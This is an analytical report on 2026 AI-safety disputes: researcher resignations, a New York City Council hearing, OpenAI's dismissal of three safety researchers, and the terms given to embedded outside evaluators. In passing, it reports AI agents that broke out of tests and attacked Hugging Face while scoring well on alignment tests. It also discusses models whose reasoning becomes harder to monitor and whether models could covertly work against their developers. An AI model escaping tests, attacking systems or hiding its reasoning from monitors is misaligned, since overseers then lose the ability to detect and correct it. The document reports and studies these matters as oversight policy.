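His criticism of Anthropic was milder than the headlines suggest. He had joined the company because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which retold his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. But he had concluded that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks. He thought that companies racing each other would inevitably compromise on safety, and that events could be out of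 control by the end of 2027.

In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced in Turkish, Coxon called for agreements between American developers on the pace of their work. He thought warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more achievable, but that preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked researchers at these companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and urged them to demand different conditions.

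Anthropic could not have granted most of this by itself, but it could have said whether it had compromised on safety to keep up with competitors and what it would do if they agreed to slow down.

Unusually, people who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He described the available techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", in a post Nolan quotes, and pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of tests.

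Hubinger and Marks are much harder for a company to dismiss as out of date or resentful than a former employee is, because they had current knowledge and still depended on Anthropic for their salaries. Their support is not strictly independent confirmation, since people at one company read the same documents and talk to each other. It also covered only part of Coxon's case. They confirmed that staff fear extinction and have no reliable method of control, and Marks agreed that competition drives the work. In the statements Nolan and Insider.gr quote, neither man agrees that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly.

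Some journalists attributed Hubinger's personal estimate to Anthropic. Financial Express wrote that the company had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The mistake is easy to make because Hubinger began with "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" before giving the figure as his personal view. Marks also said that he was not speaking for Anthropic. Hubinger's estimate does not commit the company to a position. If Anthropic had adopted the figure, it would have to explain why it continued at that level of risk.

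### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press or comment to *The Wall Street Journal* about Coxon. ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) and other copies of the AP story include a statement from the company about putting safety before speed, which it made before he resigned.

The closest thing to a corporate reply came on 12 September, four days after his posts, when Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, the essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman endorsed the plan, as Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) noted, and Elon Musk agreed that development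 needed to slow down.

Amodei's second and third steps are close to what Coxon had asked for. In this history, a chief executive has rarely agreed in public with so much of a former employee's remedy. Amodei also acted on the step that did not depend on rivals, and outside evaluators could help settle whether Anthropic cuts corners.

The essay does not fully answer Coxon. Coxon had predicted that competition would force compromises on safety, and the press accounts quote nothing from Amodei about whether that had already happened at Anthropic. They also quote no response to Hubinger, who had said that Anthropic lacked a plan for the technology it was racing to build. A company that favours a slowdown for everyone can still owe its own staff an explanation of why it continues in the meantime.

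### David Robinson and Geoffrey Irving

Robinson and Irving published essays on Saturday 3 October. Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, called his essay in *The Atlantic* "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but argued that this was not enough when the company hurried from one launch to the next.

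He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He thought trial and error had become too dangerous, and that developers needed "something much closer to perfection the first time". He argued that new rules or laws would not achieve this unless the companies also changed how they worked. He asked them to learn from people who run nuclear plants and airlines, and to develop a new science of controlling AI systems that act on their own.

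A reasonable defence of iterative deployment is that thousands of users find faults that a small test team misses, and a company can usually correct a bad answer within days. This defence is much weaker when a single failure could do irreversible damage. Robinson's own example, the attack on Hugging Face, supports his argument less than it seems to. The attack began in an internal test, so it is good evidence of careless testing but weak evidence about releasing products early.

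OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. That answer concerns a few large decisions by senior managers, whereas Robinson had written about how everyone works between them. A company can pause for two weeks and then return to the same habits. OpenAI could have given a more relevant answer by saying whether it employs specialists from nuclear power or aviation, or how often a safety objection has delayed a launch.

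Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, had spent much of his career on ways for people to supervise AI systems they cannot easily check. In 2018 he, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *Time*, Irving wrote that recent warnings were "understating the severity of the situation", gave his estimate of about 50%, and said that what people do over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome.

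He had left OpenAI and DeepMind years earlier, and he did not accuse either company of a particular failure in the passages Financial Express quotes. Neither company seems to have replied. His essay shows how worried a respected specialist is, but OpenAI could not have used it to find a fault in its own procedures.

### The New York City Council hearing

Two days later, the New York City Council questioned both former insiders and company representatives. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that it was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022 and that the council was considering ten bills on AI. Coxon testified voluntarily, while Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, testified under subpoena.

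The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people to the hearing only after Julie Menin, the council's speaker, warned that she could subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

Coxon told the council that people were more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He wanted companies to develop the most advanced models more slowly, and thought that a "kill switch", one of the council's proposals, might help only in the short term. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore".

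Kokotajlo argued that developers are poor at noticing when a model has harmful aims because they train these systems instead of designing them. He called the field "more like psychology than engineering". He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had received reasonable-looking scores in alignment tests, and that OpenAI had needed days to discover what they had done. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three and repeated his account of the Pentagon contract. Asked about competition with China, he said misaligned AI would be everyone's adversary, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). He also criticised Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body.

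Four company witnesses testified under oath:

- **Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations.** Menin asked each company to put a number on the worst-case risk. Dwyer said she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Companies should train only models for which they can make "an extremely strong case" that people will stay in control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported.
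- **Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.** Graham welcomed "smart regulation", saw a role for state and local governments, and said that getting AI wrong would have real consequences.
- **Alice Friend, who works on AI policy at Google.** Friend supported a comprehensive federal framework and said that conduct that is illegal without AI remains illegal with it.
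- **Shane Cahill, Meta's AI policy director for legislation.** Meta's written statement, which CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* quotes, described safety as "core to everything we do".

Dwyer's answer deserves more credit than Menin gave it. A probability for an event that has never happened can seem more exact than it is, and requiring a strong case for control would put the burden of proof on the developer. But Dwyer did not say who would judge the case or whether anyone outside OpenAI could see it. If the company's own managers decide, her standard is hard to distinguish from an assurance that they are being careful. And if even a 1% risk is unacceptable, a company must be able to tell whether the risk is below 1%, which raises again the question she had refused to answer.

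News reports of the hearing do not quote any company witness on whether staff still review AI-written code or on what happened to Turner's proposal. The full record, available in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, may contain more, since the hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers.

One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for violations they report. Menin told Chen that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" (*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026). Research on corporate fraud suggests that such rewards encourage people to come forward, but the rewards would not help someone like Coxon, who warned mainly about conduct that no law forbids.

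### Forecasts and claims that people can check

The critics who call these forecasts untestable have a mathematical point. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 50% and another puts it at 10%, and a manager trusts them equally. If humanity survives the decade, the first researcher had given that result a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.9. The manager's trust in the second rises only to

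0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help show which of the two forecasts was more accurate, even though they call for very different policies, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to compare them. Coxon's prediction about the end of 2027 can be checked sooner, but "out of control" is so vague that people would probably disagree about whether it had come true.

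This criticism doesn't apply to much of what the former insiders and their colleagues said, because many of their claims are about documents, dates and working habits.

| Claim | Who made it | What would settle it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code, and staff do not check it carefully | Coxon | Records of who reviewed each change, and how many faults they missed | First half supported by Amodei; quality of review unknown |
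| OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face attack | Kokotajlo | Dates in the incident records | Correct |
| The attacking agents had reasonable-looking alignment scores | Kokotajlo | The models' test results from before the attack | Unconfirmed |
| Google signed before executives finished reviewing 25 pages of safeguards | Turner | Emails and the date of the signature | Turner's account only |
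| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | A written plan that other specialists could examine | Stated by a senior employee; no known denial |
| OpenAI launches models too quickly to take enough care | Robinson | Near-miss reports, and launches delayed after objections | OpenAI rejects the criticism |

The first entry is based partly on Amodei's June statement, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. For the second entry, OpenAI reported in August that it had discovered the attack on 20 July, a week after it ended.

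Robinson's claim about culture is the hardest of these to measure, but other industries have tried. Boeing asked the employees who certified its aircraft whether they had felt undue pressure. An AI developer could ask its safety staff the same question every year and publish the results.

### Grading the replies

The grades cover what is publicly known. "Received" is easy to meet when a warning has reached 100 million people, so the later columns matter more.

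| Warning | Received | Assessed | Answered with reasons | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, Anthropic | Yes | Unknown; he named no specific failure | Thanks, and a correction about his job | Nothing specific to act on |
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Presumably | Unknown | No known answer to her proposals | No known change |
| Turner, Google | Yes, by Hassabis | Begun but not finished, according to Turner | A denial that principles had changed | No; Google signed |
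| Pacing the Frontier | Yes; some executives signed | Unknown | Public endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic | In part; the request was to the government |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Yes | Unknown | In part, through Amodei's essay | In part; a commitment to outside evaluators |
| Coxon, OpenAI | Yes | Unknown | In part; Altman endorsed Amodei's plan | In part; Altman made the same commitment |
| Robinson, OpenAI | Yes | Unknown | A short statement that did not address culture | No known change to working practices |
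| Irving, no particular company | – | – | No known reply | – |

Anthropic responded best, although Hubinger and Marks deserve some of the credit for answering Coxon's claims more directly than the company did. Companies seldom let senior staff publicly confirm a critic's account in the month of a resignation, and Anthropic is not known to have punished either man. Google responded worst, because Turner had given it a proposal that it could have adopted, amended or rejected with reasons before it signed.

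Many of the entries in the second column are "Unknown." An outside evaluator working inside Anthropic could investigate whether people check AI-written code. If Anthropic published the result, its grade for Coxon's warning could change.

### Whether the resignations moved the companies

Amodei's September essay followed Coxon's resignation by four days, but the resignation may not have prompted it, because he had been making similar arguments all year. In January he published a 38-page essay, covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), about the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. In June he complained that political institutions were far too slow for the technology. He then signed the July letter, six weeks before Coxon said anything in public.

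The incidents are another possible cause. During the summer, before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of tests, and paused some evaluations. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack in his thread, so the same events may have led him to leave and Amodei to write. That could explain the close timing even if neither influenced the other.

The effect of pressure from current staff is just as hard to isolate. Nolan writes that the companies paused training partly because of growing concern among researchers, which had led to the July letter. But those researchers were also reacting to the incidents, and their chief executives had helped draft the letter or signed it.

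Judging by other companies, a resignation seems neither sufficient nor necessary to make a company change course. Google went ahead with its contract despite losing Turner, and Anthropic made no known change after Sharma left in February. Musk called for a slowdown in September, although no prominent researcher had just left SpaceXAI in protest. The comparison is weak, though, because none of the researchers who left earlier had Coxon's audience, and Musk may have been responding to the same publicity.

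Dated drafts of Amodei's essay would be much better evidence. If the commitment to outside evaluators appears in a draft from August, Coxon could only have affected the timing. If it first appears on 9 September, the case for his influence is strong. Minutes from that week's board meetings could help in the same way.

Coxon's effect on politicians is easier to trace. He testified in New York at Menin's request, and representatives of four developers had to answer questions under oath the same day. The hearing was not due to him alone, since Chen reports that it followed a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

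## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the rules for outside evaluators, October and November 2026

On 1 October 2026, four days before the New York hearing, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had argued their case from inside the company. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had been working on an agreement among developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had signed the July letter on pacing AI. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers say was a pretext.

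### What the researchers had been working on

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have written out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, as they solve a problem. OpenAI's monitoring software reads these steps. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, that urged developers to keep these steps readable. They feared new designs in which a model does more of its reasoning internally and writes down less of it.

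Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* story, gives the fullest account of what followed. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

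Korbak was meanwhile working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help analyse the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

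On 1 September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 pm and fired them.

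Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*. OpenAI had reason to worry about secrets getting out. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI published its main statement on 9 October, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces it in full. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints posts by Korbak and Wang. The table also uses statements from both sides to *The Wall Street Journal*.

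| | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | They violated "clear policies" on handling it | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company |
| Other misconduct | A "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers have described; OpenAI has not specified it | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, Balesni kept his managers informed, and disappearing messages are normal security practice |
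| Wang and an executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself | OpenAI told her that repeated access was the reason. She had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |
| Safety concerns | It has never fired anyone for raising them | Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models |

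Nobody has publicly disputed that OpenAI inspected the phones, that Korbak worked with METR, that some chats with Greenblatt disappeared, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. Both sides also agree that the three had spoken up about safety for months, and OpenAI praised them for it. Korbak had written, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The post supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, at least until the autumn.

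The two accounts may be partly compatible. Korbak told the *Journal* that OpenAI accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". A researcher could have permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt but not to send it by Signal, and could break a rule about which app to use without giving away a secret. But OpenAI has publicly accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, which is a more serious charge, and its statement is misleading if its evidence concerns only the app.

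OpenAI's reason for dismissing Wang is less clear. She says the company gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, then told her she was dismissed for using it. A spokeswoman now says the access was not the problem. OpenAI may object to something Wang did with an email she read, but she denies sharing the contents, and the company has not said what else it objects to.

The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as hoping that what happened was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That would explain the dismissals without a leak or a plot. Investigators under pressure to find a leaker could easily have read too much into deleted messages. If Korbak is right that many people in Silicon Valley use the setting that deletes messages for security, an investigator can infer little from it about who leaked.

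Several records would help to decide between the accounts:

- the investigators' report, with the document or message that each researcher allegedly mishandled
- the written rules for contact with METR as they stood in August, and Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt
- the access log for the executive's inbox, which would show whether Wang opened one email or many
- OpenAI's treatment of other employees who used Signal with outsiders or had leftover access to someone's inbox

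The last comparison is probably the best test for a pretext, because a company that enforces a neglected rule only against its critics is punishing the criticism. The deleted messages, which may be unrecoverable, might have helped either side by proving a leak or clearing the researchers.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish a personnel file but doesn't explain why the company gave the three researchers nothing in writing. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, at least learned which document the company objected to.

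Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's history. That history is a good reason to ask the company for proof, but it can't show what these three people did. OpenAI's directors could ask an outside law firm to examine the evidence and, with the researchers' consent, publish the firm's findings on each allegation. In 2024, the company published only a summary of an outside law firm's review of Sam Altman's dismissal.

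### Three requests that OpenAI accepted

The researchers published an open letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's directors and several of its safety committees. They asked OpenAI to:

1. Keep its September commitment to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it.
2. Preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
3. Continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside ones.

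A research leader at OpenAI had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. In its public statement the next day, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors and that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry, "including from OpenAI".

OpenAI had little reason to refuse the three requests, and Mowshowitz points out that it would have expressed support for them whether or not it meant it. The agreement on monitoring also leaves open the difficult question of what OpenAI would do if a rival gained an advantage from a less readable design. Balesni's proposal was meant to answer that question. He had presented it to senior people months earlier, and no public account describes how they assessed it.

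The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI has since published protocols for its new outside assessors, but is not known to have published general rules for staff who talk to other safety groups.

### How a dismissal teaches a rule

When a written rule is unclear, employees infer the real one from whom the company punishes. Like colleagues who still work at OpenAI, the three researchers talked to outside evaluators, criticised the company on X, and pressed senior people for safer designs. Two of them also discussed work with an outsider on Signal, and Wang opened the wrong email. Because OpenAI has not said which conduct was unacceptable, a cautious colleague may avoid all of it.

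The effect does not depend on whether OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Suppose an engineer at first sees a 5% chance that the company punishes close contact with outside safety groups. She also thinks that dismissals like these would be ten times as likely if it did. After the news, she should raise her estimate to about

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34%.

She still thinks retaliation is the less likely explanation. But talking to an evaluator is optional and brings her no personal benefit, while losing her job could cost her a year's pay or more, so she may well keep quiet. If OpenAI had shown that the three researchers handed over secret designs, she would have had little reason to change her estimate, because almost any company would fire people for that.

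An explanation would therefore have protected OpenAI's other staff as well as the researchers. It might also have exposed the company to a lawsuit or revealed the secret it wanted to protect. But OpenAI could have described the type of violation without naming the secret, for example by saying somebody had sent a technical document to a person without clearance.

There is some evidence of a chilling effect, though it comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that employees might be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on. Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly, but they might be silent out of fear or loyalty, or because they knew something outsiders didn't. An anonymous staff survey run by someone outside the company could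 distinguish these explanations.

California's SB 53 may not reassure them much, since it does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report a danger.

### The letter from House Democrats

On the day the *Journal* broke the story, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

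The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about unmonitored tests.

The lawmakers asked the right questions about the dismissals, but they assumed part of the answer when they wrote in their letter that OpenAI had fired apparent whistleblowers "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". The researchers accept that they talked to outsiders but deny sharing anything confidential. Whether they did is the main fact in dispute, and it also affects whether the promise the lawmakers wanted would have covered them.

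OpenAI had until 13 November to reply. No reply is known to be public, though the company may have responded privately. After the August letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) posted links to the replies from both OpenAI and Anthropic and called OpenAI's "insufficient", partly because the company had not released its logs. Because the office posted those replies, the lack of a similar post this time is weak evidence that OpenAI had not replied. Twenty members of the minority party had no power to compel a reply. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of the House and can issue subpoenas through its committees.

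### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer, whom OpenAI calls embedded assessors, could check a safety claim without waiting for someone to resign. They can read logs that former employees can no longer open and find problems that nobody has reported. Their own employer pays them, so the developer can end their access but cannot fire them.

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September to let outside evaluators in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Altman committed to "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI post that describes one of the accord's clauses as an agreement to "independent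 assessments of our safety controls". That clause is a weaker promise than employee-like access because a company could satisfy it with a narrow review.

OpenAI had already worked with outside evaluators. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI piloted a closer arrangement with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the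 evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was separate and brief. Mother Jones reports that three researchers spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong or overconfident.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

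Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

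UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer can therefore mention a worry to an evaluator informally, knowing that management has approved such conversations in general. Korbak thought he had similar permission at OpenAI, but he lost his job.

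Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

Only METR has reached the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

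Reuters reported in October that during negotiations over these terms, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as talks went on. Both companies still choose their own reviewers. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators permanently station inspectors in large banks, but banks cannot choose or dismiss those inspectors.

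The group's size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading what the company produces will take most of their time. He is probably right about a complete audit, but six people could still settle a specific question, such as Coxon's claim about unchecked code.

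### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms from the announcements. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) give further details on Apollo.

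| | What it will examine | Time and staff | What it may publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Not found | Not found | One training run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, awaits agreement on scope |
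| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good and broad enough | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not found | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

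The Apollo agreement goes much further than the summer pilot. If all six researchers work full time, Apollo will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI, compared with about one and a half in the pilot. Apollo can examine training code and data, and test saved copies of a model from different stages of training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. METR can decide what to investigate within its one training run, so it also has some room to find things OpenAI did not expect.

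Apollo has less freedom when it talks to staff. OpenAI selects the employees, although Apollo can suggest names, and follow-up questions about confidential matters have to go through the company. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

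There is a sensible reason for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to withdraw. But if an engineer told Apollo that her team had switched off a monitor, Apollo would have to find evidence of this in the records it can see or ask OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing claim. OpenAI might also be able to guess who had talked, because it chose the people Apollo could meet.

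Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's use, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down. The work could still make the models safer, but it offers the public little independent assurance.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

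Critics say these terms fall well short of employee-like access. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack, where Balesni and his colleagues had argued about model design. *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, Pravda.ru's retelling of an NPR report, says the assessors can hold substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list and must involve OpenAI before talking to anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that unrestricted interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

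All three dismissed researchers criticised the agreements. Korbak wrote that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched evaluators haggle with the company over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised that access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate.

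OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. She said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally.

Raila is right that no common standard exists, but OpenAI had examples to follow. Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier. METR had also published a proposal, in which it asked for private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions. It suggested access comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work on the training run would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

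By that measure OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised, but it has not clearly broken the promise, because the reported versions give no deadline and OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the agreements reasonable collaborations if broader ones follow. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR, but that has not happened so far.

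The agreements also leave out much of what former insiders have complained about. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An engineer who found that someone had skipped a required test could not count on any of them to investigate. Transluce may come closest in 2027, when it hopes to study how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions. METR's assignment at Anthropic already covers that company's practices.

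However, Apollo will examine part of Korbak and Balesni's warning. One of the four claims it will assess is that people could detect a model's reasoning if the model tried to subvert its developers. OpenAI might withhold details of a new architecture as intellectual property, just as Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR, but Apollo could still test how much of a model's reasoning appears in the text the model writes. Apollo's reports are supposed to list the questions it could not assess.

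## The cost of acting on a warning and the cost of ignoring it, August to December 2026

If METR or Apollo finds that a warning was right, the developer still has to decide whether to act on it. The company bears most of the burden of a precaution, usually a delay, while other people bear most of the damage from an accident. Managers may therefore reject a precaution even when they believe the warning.

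### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an engineer warns that a model could cause $500 billion of damage, and that more work on containment would cut the chance of this by 2 percentage points. The work is worth 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion, to society. The work also delays the launch, which costs the company $3 billion, so the net gain to society is $7 billion.

The company's calculation is different. If it would bear only 10% of the damage from an accident, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, the work would save it $1 billion in expected losses and cost it $3 billion. A manager who cares only about profit would therefore decline to do the work.

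He would accept if the company bore more than 30% of the harm, because it would then save more than the $3 billion that the delay costs. He would also accept if the delay cost little enough. Much of the $3 billion is business lost to rivals who launch first. If they delayed too, the cost might fall below $1 billion, and even a company that bore 10% of the harm would gain by waiting.

| | Cost of the delay | Share of the harm the company bears | What the precaution saves the company | Decision |
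|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company delays alone | $3 billion | 10% | $1 billion | Declines |
| It delays alone, under stricter liability | $3 billion | 35% | $3.5 billion | Accepts |
| Its rivals delay too | $0.8 billion | 10% | $1 billion | Accepts |

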